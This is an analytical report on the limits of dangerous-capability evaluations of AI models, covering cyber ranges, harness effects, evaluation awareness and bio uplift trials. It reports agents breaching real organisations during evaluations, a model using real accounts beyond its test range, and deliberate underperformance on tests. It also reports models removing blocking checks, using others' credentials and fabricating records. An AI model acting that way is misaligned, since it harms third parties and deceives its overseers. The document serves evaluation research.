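Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alarm and shut out the attacker. Haigh said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

Even modest defenders can greatly reduce the chance that a long attack succeeds. Suppose a model would always complete a 32-step attack on an undefended network. If a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, the model's chance of finishing falls to 0.95³², or 19%. If the team has a 10% chance at each step, the model's chance falls to 3.4%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the team's chance of stopping the attack at one step doesn't depend on whether it missed earlier steps. But a team that has missed ten steps because nobody is reading the alerts will probably miss the eleventh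 too. With the same average chance per step, attacks on real networks would therefore succeed more often than this calculation suggests.

The NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable, Diario TI reports, but detection helps only if defenders react in time. An attack that started at six in the evening and took as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would end at about half past nine the next morning. One that took as long as its fastest run would end before midnight. A company whose security staff work office hours might discover either attack only after it was over.

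An unguarded range can't show how quietly a model could work if it had to. When alarms have no consequences, the model has no reason to avoid them, so a noisy attack on the range is poor evidence that the model would be noisy elsewhere. A quieter attack might also take much longer, which would give defenders more time. Testing this would require a range with a security team and a scoring rule that ends the attempt when the team catches the attacker.

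However, missing defenders do little to weaken an aggregate pass, so they add almost nothing to the gap share. As with Anthropic's hacking challenges, the exercise is easier than the real task, so a model that can't take over an unguarded network on its own is unlikely to take over a similar guarded one.

Adding defenders can make a pass less reassuring. A model might fail to complete an attack because a skilled team stopped it, yet succeed against a company that has no such team. Developers who replaced all their unguarded ranges with guarded ones would learn less about the danger to small firms, although they would better understand the danger to well-defended targets such as banks.

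| Type of range | If the model fails | If the model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network without defenders | It probably can't take over stronger networks of the same kind on its own | It can take over weak networks once inside, but might not get past good defences |
| Hardened network without defenders | It may still be able to take over weaker networks | It can get past fixed protections, but a security team might stop it |
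| Hardened network with a security team | It may still succeed where nobody is watching | It can probably defeat similar defences in practice |

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy belong in the second row. They are evidence that the model could not take over a hardened network on its own under AISI's conditions, but they do not show what it could do to the many networks that are easier to attack.

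### What attackers could add

A test gives the model a target, but criminals can look for an easy one. In the example above, a model with a 3.4% chance against each guarded network has an even chance of breaking into at least one of 20 if the attempts are independent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 20 attempts would cost about $3,400. According to Help Net Security, Haigh thinks the latest models may well be able to break into some British companies without human help, based on the security practices the NCSC usually finds.

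Attackers can also get in through people. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC's annual report for the year to the end of August 2026 found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: weaknesses in public-facing applications, phishing (messages that trick people into giving away access), misuse of valid accounts, and weaknesses in remote services. A range that starts inside the network tests none of these as a way in. A range could add a public-facing application, but without users it couldn't test whether a model's messages would fool an employee. A model whose main contribution to an attack was a convincing email could fail every range and still be dangerous.

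A person can also steer the model. AISI says a human operator, better tools or a larger budget could improve on its results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A skilled operator could recognise a dead end sooner, supply a missing tool or bring information from an earlier break-in.

However, inexperienced people may gain little from steering a model. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares two RAND studies that used the same capture-the-flag challenges. In the earlier study, people generally struggled even with AI help. The uplift was not statistically significant, and AI users almost never solved the harder challenges. The later study gave the challenges to Sonnet and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a tool that lets a model act on a computer. The agents solved every one in under an hour with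 little guidance.

The models had improved between the rounds, and the agents also did the work themselves instead of advising a person, so the comparison can't show how much each change mattered. But it does show an important difference from biology, where a novice still has to handle the cells in the laboratory. A novice attacker can hand the whole job to an agent. The earlier result was reassuring about people who used AI as an adviser, but it would have been a poor guide to what similar people could do with an agent a short time later.

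### Tests on real systems

Some evaluators replace the simulated target with real software. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, has a suite called FrontierCyber that uses real systems grouped by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model could therefore attack some real systems even though it never solved Zero Energy, and a suite containing only the hardest range would have missed this.

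AISI tried several models on its own research platform. One found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could have reached other users' work and data. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would have been unlikely to reveal it.

Nobody had planted that weakness for a test, so this is good evidence that the skills AISI measures on its ranges carry over to at least one real system. But it is a single case, and the platform's owners ran the exercise to find mistakes in its setup. The software was real, but the exercise didn't involve a determined outside attacker or a security team trying to stop one.

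### Attacks outside tests

Cyber ranges leave out the human attackers and defenders involved in real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. People chose the targets, and the model did most of the technical work, so the campaign's success depended on the operators' choices as well as the model's skill. Some of the organisations' defences failed, but most apparently held.

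The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers combine AI models with conventional hacking tools, and some of the attacks have compromised systems or interrupted services. The attacks have become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave the attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked.

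This is a problem for suites that look for the hardest attack a model can complete. A model might fail the hard attacks in every test and still let criminals attempt many more routine attacks than before. A harder range wouldn't reveal this danger. Evaluators would have to measure how many routine attacks somebody could run with the model in a week, and at what cost.

A recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions shows how uncertain such evidence can be. The department announced on 27 November that some online services were disrupted, and three days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some services were still offline a week after the attack. But the government has not said which tools the attackers used,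 and Burnham spoke before investigators had finished their work. It isn't yet clear whether AI made the attack possible or only quicker.

In other cases, AI agents attacked real organisations without anyone asking them to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. METR counted about 1,200 agents, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches.

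AISI also reports that agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. In its account of evaluations by outside organisations, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, while being tested on an AISI range, used real accounts and services outside the range that it didn't need for the task. Its attempt failed, and AISI identified the activity on 28 July after security monitoring had flagged unusual data transfers.

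These incidents are strong evidence on a few points. The Hugging Face breach shows that a real technology company's defences can fail against agents, and that one attack may involve hundreds of agents, which a single-agent test can't measure. The AISI incident shows that ordinary monitoring can catch an agent, though perhaps late. After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in an NCSC statement that detection after the fact would not be enough.

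The incidents can't show how often real defences fail, because nobody knows how many attacks there were. Successful attacks that nobody noticed are missing, as are most attempts that a firewall blocked and nobody investigated. Developers can see misuse of the models they run themselves, but not what somebody does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking abilities during 2027, so the misuse that developers can't see will probably matter more.

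The agents in the evaluation incidents were also unusual attackers. They had large computing budgets and instructions to hack something, and they reached real organisations because of mistakes or weaknesses in the tests' containment. Criminals have different budgets and usually choose victims for money or information. A rate calculated from the evaluation breaches would therefore be a poor estimate of the danger from criminals, even if every breach were known.

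National figures are broader but have a similar limitation. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant. These figures include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so they can't show what share of attempts succeeded. The reporting year also ended just before September, when the NCSC says AI-assisted attacks began to rise.

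## Test conditions that can lower every score at once

The tests in a suite usually share a model, a set of tools, a computing budget and a team of evaluators. If the tools are poor or the budget is too small, the model can score below its real ability in every subject at once. Written biology questions, long software tasks and cyber ranges leave out different parts of the real danger, but combining them does not prevent this shared error.

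Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, further training or computing budget. A low score shows only what the model did with the elicitation it received. In its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) warned that it was not highly confident in its elicitation of the model's capabilities for deception and sabotage.

The tests may also all be run on a version of the model that differs from the one the developer releases. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model, according to thezvi. Testing the stronger version erred on the side of caution, but a weaker early version would have made every result too reassuring.

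### One model on two setups

The clearest measurement of how much a test's setup can matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of general reasoning rather than dangerous capabilities. Players must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games, and they score higher for solving them in fewer actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, published on the same day in September 2026.

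The two runs used different harnesses, the software that presents the games to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

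| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Evaluators can't fix this problem with a fixed safety margin, because the loss varies with reasoning effort. The Standard harness lowered the model's score by 36 points at maximum effort but by 80 at low effort, so lowering the pass mark by 36 points would not have been enough at low effort. Spending more on computation wouldn't have helped much either. The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every level, and according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model scored 34 points higher there with no reasoning effort than it did on the Standard harness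 with the maximum.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because a common, minimal setup allows a fair comparison between companies' models. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities need to know what somebody could achieve with the best features available, so the higher score is the relevant one for them. The effect is probably unusually large in these games, where a player has to remember what it has learned. Better memory would help a model much less with a single written question, but it might help a lot on a cyber range.

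OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

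OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate a disappointing score on a public benchmark. A developer has less reason to question a low score on a danger test, because the low score makes the model easier to release. The developer may also see no odd result to investigate. If every test in the suite uses the same weak harness, all the scores will be low and will seem to confirm one another.

### Budgets and tools in danger tests

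The best evidence of this effect in a dangerous capability suite comes from AISI's two early cyber ranges, where models improved steadily when AISI allowed them more computation. A failure on those ranges is therefore evidence about what a model can do with a particular amount of computation, and much weaker evidence about what an attacker could do with ten times as much.

Problems with tools may also have contributed to the low feasibility scores in the biology tests of Mythos 5.2. According to a passage of the system card quoted by thezvi, the teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed at least partly to particular products and tool use rather than to the model's ability. Nobody has published an estimate of how much higher the reports would have scored without those problems. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence of what the model can do, although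 the card also describes errors of judgement that better software might not fix.

### Recognising a test

A model can also lower its own scores by recognising a test (evaluation awareness) and deliberately underperforming on it (sandbagging). Most people try harder when they know they are sitting an exam, so recognition alone doesn't make a score too low.

There is plenty of evidence that models recognise tests. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the first spontaneous signs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which remarked in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases that a scenario could be a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude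 Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*.

Those early figures rely on what a model says, which is unreliable because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and its comments about being tested can increase without it recognising tests more often. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these comments than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card.

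Anthropic therefore also looks for unspoken recognition, and its audits found signs of it in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts. A judge model scored the evidence in each transcript from 1 to 10, and Anthropic counted those that scored 6 or higher. According to cheema, the share was 32% for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, both earlier models.

The older and newer percentages don't form a single trend, because the researchers used different scenarios and counted different signs that a model had recognised a test. Both sets of percentages also come from tests of how models behave, not of what they can do. Dangerous capability tests may be easier to recognise, since few real tasks look like a capture-the-flag challenge.

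### Underperforming on a test

There is much less evidence that models underperform on purpose. In *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations*, Apollo Research considered it unlikely that the models of the time were using their awareness of being evaluated to hide dangerous capabilities. According to Kumari, Anthropic's August 2026 report gives two broad reasons why a model might sandbag. It might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, or it might have a misaligned motive, such as improving its chances of being deployed or reducing the monitoring it faces.

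A small experiment from November 2026 shows that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

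peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covered a single artificial environment. It also measured a change in honesty, not in ability. On a capability test, a model that takes fewer improper shortcuts may score lower, but the score will be a more accurate measure of what it can do. The experiment therefore supports doubts about tests of behaviour much more than doubts about tests of dangerous capabilities.

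A model could also underperform without planning to. thezvi expects developers to catch conscious sandbagging eventually but is less confident that they will catch underperformance from a lack of motivation, which clearly exists to some extent. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it is untrustworthy, raises both possibilities for Mythos Preview, arguing that the model was plausibly often aware of the relevant capability tests and that Anthropic plausibly failed to bring out its best performance.

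Anthropic uses low capability scores as part of its case that its models are safe. The first claim about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, broadly the ability to do harm without being noticed. Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false. thezvi objects that the evidence for it comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might underperform on those too. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

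Outside review has done little to settle the question. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the report can find weak reasoning, but they can't check whether the model was trying. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic says the newer model has stronger covert capabilities, though not strong enough to overturn the first claim.

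### The effect on a pass

Let q be the probability that a dangerous model underperforms on every test, for whatever reason, by enough to pass them all. If it doesn't, its chance of passing is the one that follows from the gap share and the miss rate. Assuming that q doesn't depend on whether the danger lies inside the shared gap, the chance that a dangerous model gets an aggregate pass is

q + (1 − q)(g + (1 − g)mⁿ)

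This can't fall below q, however many tests the suite contains. Adding a different type of test doesn't lower q if it uses the same model under the same conditions. A laboratory trial can show whether novices turn a model's advice into working samples, but if the model gives worse advice than it could, the trial will understate the danger just as a written test would.

The table adds q = 10% to the earlier worked example, in which evaluators start with a 20% probability of danger. All the figures are invented.

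| Suite that the model passes | Probability of danger if q is 0 | Probability of danger if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Five tests of one type | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| The same five and one laboratory trial | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| Unlimited tests with no shared gap | 0% | 2.4% |

The laboratory trial removes almost half of the remaining danger if no models underperform, but about a third if some do, because more of that danger then comes from models that would do badly on any test.

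Estimating q is difficult because q concerns only dangerous models, and nearly all the evidence comes from models that evaluators think are safe. Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. thezvi replies that evaluation awareness would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned, which is the case the assessments are supposed to detect.

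The size of q also depends on the kind of danger. A model can be dangerous when a terrorist uses it without having any bad motives of its own, and such a model has little reason to hide its ability. For that danger, poor tools, small budgets and refusals probably contribute more to q than deliberate sandbagging does. For the danger that a model will itself act against people's wishes, the motive for the harm could also lead it to underperform on tests, so q could be considerably higher.

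### Getting a truer score

Poor setups are the easiest part of the problem to address. Evaluators can run a suite on several harnesses and at several budgets, then judge the model by its best score. ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its harnesses and labels them clearly, which also helps people compare models. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

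Kumari reports that Anthropic has built test scenarios from real internal transcripts and given them realistic infrastructure to make models less likely to recognize them as tests. No published result shows that this makes capability scores more accurate. Anthropic admits that its ways of measuring recognition are imperfect, and its newest model had the highest recognition rate in its recent audits. For the main case studies in one audit, Anthropic selected transcripts in which the model didn't mention a test, but this can't rule out that the model recognized the test without saying so.

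Evaluators could instead borrow peralice's method to measure the effect of recognition, running the same capability test with and without a statement that it is a test. A large difference in scores would be informative, but a small one would be harder to interpret because the model might have recognised the test both times.

Training a model to do its best has stronger experimental support. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones. Further training consistently brought out the hidden ability, even with only one correct demonstration of the task, while better prompts did not do so reliably. One example is rarely enough to teach a difficult skill, so the models almost certainly had the ability already.

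The training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious drawback for catching dishonest models, but it matters less for judging danger. If a little training reveals an ability, someone who can train the model may be able to use that ability, whatever the reason for the low score. The honest models' improvement also suggests that ordinary testing can understate what a model can do.

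The main weakness of the experiment is that researchers deliberately taught the models to underperform. A model that developed the habit in some other way might be harder to correct, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* calls for further research to make sure the method works. Correct demonstrations can also be hard to obtain. An expert might need two weeks to produce one for an 80-hour project, and a correct demonstration of how to make a pathogen would be dangerous.

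Even an imperfect method would be worth using. If training restored full performance in 80% of the models that would otherwise underperform on every test, q in the example would fall from 10% to 2%, and the probability of danger after five passes would fall from 7.5% to 6.3%. Most of the remaining probability would come from the gap that the five tests share.

Examining a model's internal states can reveal that it recognizes a test even when it never says so, and thezvi finds some reassurance in this kind of evidence. But the judge's scores don't show how often the method misses a case. They also indicate only that recognizing the test influenced some choice, which might have been to work harder, to refuse or to behave more honestly. Evaluators would need to know how much a capability score changes when the model no longer thinks it is being tested before they could correct that score.

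## Other kinds of evidence and what each can show

When more tests of the same type can't close a gap, evaluators can look for other kinds of evidence. A trial or a real incident can reveal dangers that a whole suite of tests would miss, but such evidence may cost far more, go out of date sooner or miss other dangers.

### SecureBio's ranking

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks four kinds of evidence about whether AI makes biological attacks more likely. From lowest to highest, they are theoretical arguments, computer-based tests, real-world uplift studies and actual incidents.

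Theoretical arguments draw on past attacks, interviews with experts and AI's usefulness in other fields. SecureBio says they got research on the subject started but don't convince people who are even slightly sceptical. It compares computer-based tests to experiments on cells in a dish, which drug developers use as a compromise between reasoning about how a drug works and testing it on patients. Demonstrations, such as a transcript of a model giving dangerous advice, have no level of their own. A successful demonstration can prove that a capability exists, but a failed one is weak evidence that it doesn't.

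The table applies the ranking to the gaps that suites share and adds monitoring, which SecureBio doesn't rank. The dollar figures are SecureBio's.

| Evidence | What it can reach | Cost | When it goes out of date | Its own blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | Any step, including those nobody can safely test | Very low | When an assumption stops being true | Mistaken assumptions |
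| Computer-based tests | Missing topics, and some shared gaps if the type of test changes | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, much less to rerun | Usually after a few model generations | Physical work and, often, the user |
| Uplift trial | What people achieve with a model's help | Millions of dollars | Often with the next generation, if it found no uplift | People and obstacles outside the trial |
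| Monitoring and audits | Real users, long runs and live systems | Continuing staff and computing costs | When the model or its users change | Use that the developer can't see |
| Incidents | The whole route to harm | The harm itself | Slowly as proof of danger, quickly as reassurance | Unnoticed attacks, and what would have happened without AI |

Benchmarks and trials differ more in the cost of repeating them than in their initial cost. LAB-Bench apparently cost more than Active Site's laboratory trial, but evaluators can rerun a benchmark on a new model for a fraction of the original cost, while a second trial needs new participants and another long stretch of laboratory work. SecureBio expects researchers to repeat trials perhaps once a year, which is not often enough to cover every new model.

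How quickly a trial goes out of date depends on its result. A reader commenting on SecureBio's post points out that if one model gives uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too. But a finding of no uplift applies only to models no more helpful than the ones in the trial. Developers who want to show that a new model is safe would need a finding of no uplift, which goes out of date sooner.

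A trial can also miss a danger if it is too short, recruits the wrong people or sets tasks that are too hard. SecureBio warns that people may then read the result as "no risk". Finding a comparison group that works without AI is also getting harder as AI features spread through ordinary software.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a trial have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. Active Site's trial had more than a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold rise in the share of people who completed its core sequence, even at the low success rates it found. But fivefold is a lenient threshold for a danger this serious. A model that tripled a novice's chance of making a pathogen would also matter, and the trial was much less likely to detect that.

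### Predicting uplift from test scores

SecureBio proposes using a few trials to calibrate many cheap tests. It calls test results that track real-world uplift "correlates of uplift", after the correlates of protection in vaccine research, which are easily measured immune responses that help researchers estimate how well a vaccine will work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a formula:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

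U is the uplift ratio, meaning how well people perform with AI divided by how well they perform without it. Each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point change in that score. The calibration would work as follows:

1. Researchers run an uplift trial with an existing model and keep the participants' conversations with it.
2. They run a set of benchmarks on the same model with the same tools.
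3. They do both with several other models and calculate the values of β that best predict uplift.
4. When a new model appears, evaluators run only the benchmarks and calculate its predicted uplift, with a margin of error.
5. If the prediction crosses an agreed threshold, they run a new trial. They also run occasional trials below the threshold to check that the formula still works.

The main obstacle is a shortage of trials. SecureBio considers only one uplift study so far, Active Site's, to be large enough. Its participants could use several companies' models, so it supplies one data point for the whole group of models. Researchers need at least two data points to estimate even one β.

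Older studies can't easily fill the gap. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations of people using language models for harmful tasks. Only five reported an uplift ratio, and only one published its data. The ratios also vary between studies of the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in one Anthropic study of people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon and 1.5 in the next. A formula fitted to such results would partly reflect differences between the studies.

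Suppose researchers tested two models in separate trials, each as precise as Active Site's pooled estimate. The first model scored 30% on a benchmark and multiplied people's chance of success by 1.4, and the second scored 50% and multiplied it by 2. If each 20-point gain in benchmark score increases uplift by the same factor, a model that scores 70% should multiply success by about 2.9. But the 95% interval around this prediction runs from 0.7 to 12, so the new model could give people no help or make them 12 times as likely to succeed. With four times as many participants in each trial, the interval would shrink to between 1.4 and 5.8. If costs rose in proportion, each trial would cost about $7.6 million.

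Researchers can learn more from a single trial by studying individual mistakes. If a model failed to help participants avoid a common error, SecureBio suggests checking whether a benchmark question on the same method exposes the same weakness. If it does, evaluators can ask every new model that question. The reanalysis of the DNA task in Active Site's trial identified some of the bad advice that such questions would need to cover. It is harder to predict whether better answers would have led to success, because researchers must assume that participants would have followed the new advice and that nothing else would have stopped them.

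### When the prediction fails

Calibration works only while the relationship between scores and real help stays the same. New models might score higher without being more helpful, perhaps because the answers leaked into their training data or because they learned patterns specific to such tests. The predicted uplift would then be too high. Evaluators would probably discover this, since a high prediction leads to a new trial.

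The opposite error, in which benchmark scores stay flat while models become more helpful, is more dangerous because it doesn't trigger a trial. It can happen when a benchmark is saturated, since scores can hardly rise further. It can also happen when models improve in ways the benchmark doesn't measure, for example by coping better with vague questions or, as in RAND's hacking studies, by doing the work instead of giving advice.

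Uplift may also rise suddenly. SecureBio gives the example of coding agents, which spread extremely quickly once they were good enough for many real programming jobs, even though benchmark performance tends to rise predictably. A formula fitted to models below such a threshold would underestimate the uplift from the first model above it. Nobody knows where the thresholds in biology are, or whether test scores can be used to predict them.

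A test calibrated on a trial's results has the same gaps as the trial. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials for its trial, so a benchmark calibrated on the results would predict success only for people who already have both, and ten such benchmarks would share that gap.

A trial's harmless tasks are also stand-ins for dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing tasks by features such as the expertise and tools they require, then measuring whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. They present the details as an example that needs testing, and their suggested standards are inconsistent. In the main text, they call for a stand-in that explains more than 25% of the variation in uplift on similar tasks, but in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. A stand-in that barely met the second standard would be a poor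 basis for ruling out a danger.

### The critics' case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues that research on the subject lacks both a sound account of how AI would lead to biological harm and robust ways to test it. After finding information and making a plan, an attacker must still get materials, make the pathogen and release it. As of December 2024, Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study linking better access to information with success at these later stages.

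One review covered four studies of people using language models to plan attacks. One study gave students the models but had no comparison group using only the internet. Two had such a group and found no statistically significant uplift. The fourth, Anthropic's study of Claude 3, reported "minor uplift" without full details. The company Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the four, so any weakness in its approach could have affected most of the evidence.

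Peppin and colleagues recommend studying the whole chain, paying more attention to models built or trained for biology, and running experiments with realistic conditions and clear controls. They also write that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI increases biological risk.

Their criticism of the methods is convincing, and Active Site has since run the kind of experiment they wanted, for part of the chain. But their conclusion that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk goes further than the evidence allows. If the planning studies were too weak to justify alarm, they can't offer much reassurance either. A small study can easily miss a substantial effect, so a non-significant result isn't proof of safety. For such results, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough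 to matter.

Studying the whole chain could raise the estimated danger as well as lower it. Suppose an attack has five stages and a person has a 50% chance of completing each, so the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 17%, more than five times as high. A study of any one stage would find an improvement of only 40%. This invented example assumes that AI helps at every stage, which nobody has shown.

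SecureBio accepts many of the critics' points, including that the link between test scores and potential harm is poorly understood. But it replies that people who reject computer-based tests altogether are demanding evidence that is impossible to get, because trials are too expensive and new releases come too quickly. Waiting for better evidence also has downsides, which SecureBio thinks critics rarely consider.

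This is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't make a pass stronger evidence. Developers also choose their own release schedules, so if a trial can't finish before a planned release, they can delay the release or add safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. SecureBio's own argument supports such caution, since SecureBio considers wrongly ruling out a danger far worse than a false alarm.

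### A benchmark with a laboratory check

A cheaper way to narrow the gap is to give agents practical tasks on a computer and check some of the results in a laboratory. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) did this with three tasks: designing DNA fragments, disguising DNA orders so that suppliers' safety checks miss them, and writing code for a laboratory robot. Each task represents one step on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence.

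Eight models attempted each task ten times, and software scored the results. For comparison, biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, plus at least two years of programming experience, spent 175 hours on the same tasks.

| Task | Average expert score | Range of average model scores | Models with a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 33% | 70% to 100% | 8 |
| Evading suppliers' checks | 22% | 39% to 78% | 4 |
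| Programming a laboratory robot | 20% | 51% to 100% | 8 |

Every model with a usable score beat the median expert, but on the evasion task three models refused every attempt and a fourth refused more than 90% of them. Models did worst on this task, which has no published method to follow.

The comparison probably exaggerates the models' advantage in biology. The experts had to write code, although many would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand, and some lost marks for programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues also think early feedback would have improved the experts' scores. The comparison was cheap, though. The 34 scored submissions cost about $6,800 in fees, at $200 each.

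For the laboratory check, o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, wrote code for a robot to join pieces of harmless DNA. A person told the model where the materials were, loaded its code and passed back any error messages. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the right DNA. Three successes out of three imply, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 37% under those conditions.

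The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that it didn't always check its work thoroughly in the simulation, whereas in the laboratory the person kept sending errors back to it until the code ran. The person didn't correct the code, but this little help was apparently enough to bring out ability that the automated test had missed.

The check also shows that a robot can replace some of the manual skill that written tests can't measure. But the experiments used a commercial kit with the supplier's own test DNA, and people still had to prepare the robot and do the follow-up work. The experiments included no novices and no comparison group, so they can't show how much uplift the model gives. Liu and colleagues say that the benchmark is far from comprehensive and that an agent can largely solve its tasks by writing code.

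### Monitoring and auditing

Monitoring covers real users and real tasks, which no test can fully reproduce. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods the company combines: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which AI agents search for failures. The post is about whether models behave as intended, not dangerous capabilities, but the same methods could provide evidence about both.

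Fixed tests help OpenAI compare generations of models and check whether a correction worked. But they cover only known risks in selected environments, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026). Auditing agents get large computing budgets and can look for problems that nobody wrote a test for. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records.

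An audit is much better at proving that a problem exists than at measuring how common it is. РБК-Україна notes that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and that they don't show how often a problem occurs in real use. If an audit finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how likely those auditors were to find a problem if there was one.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen have also compared a test directly with real use. Their study, published on 3 November, examined whether six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae.

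The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the difference. They mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the test materials. Some models may have ignored a genuine warning because they thought it was a trick.

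This test therefore made the models look less safe than they were in use. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample. Still, the difference varied so much between models that evaluators couldn't correct the scores by adding a fixed number of points. OpenAI also warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so any correction would need frequent updating.

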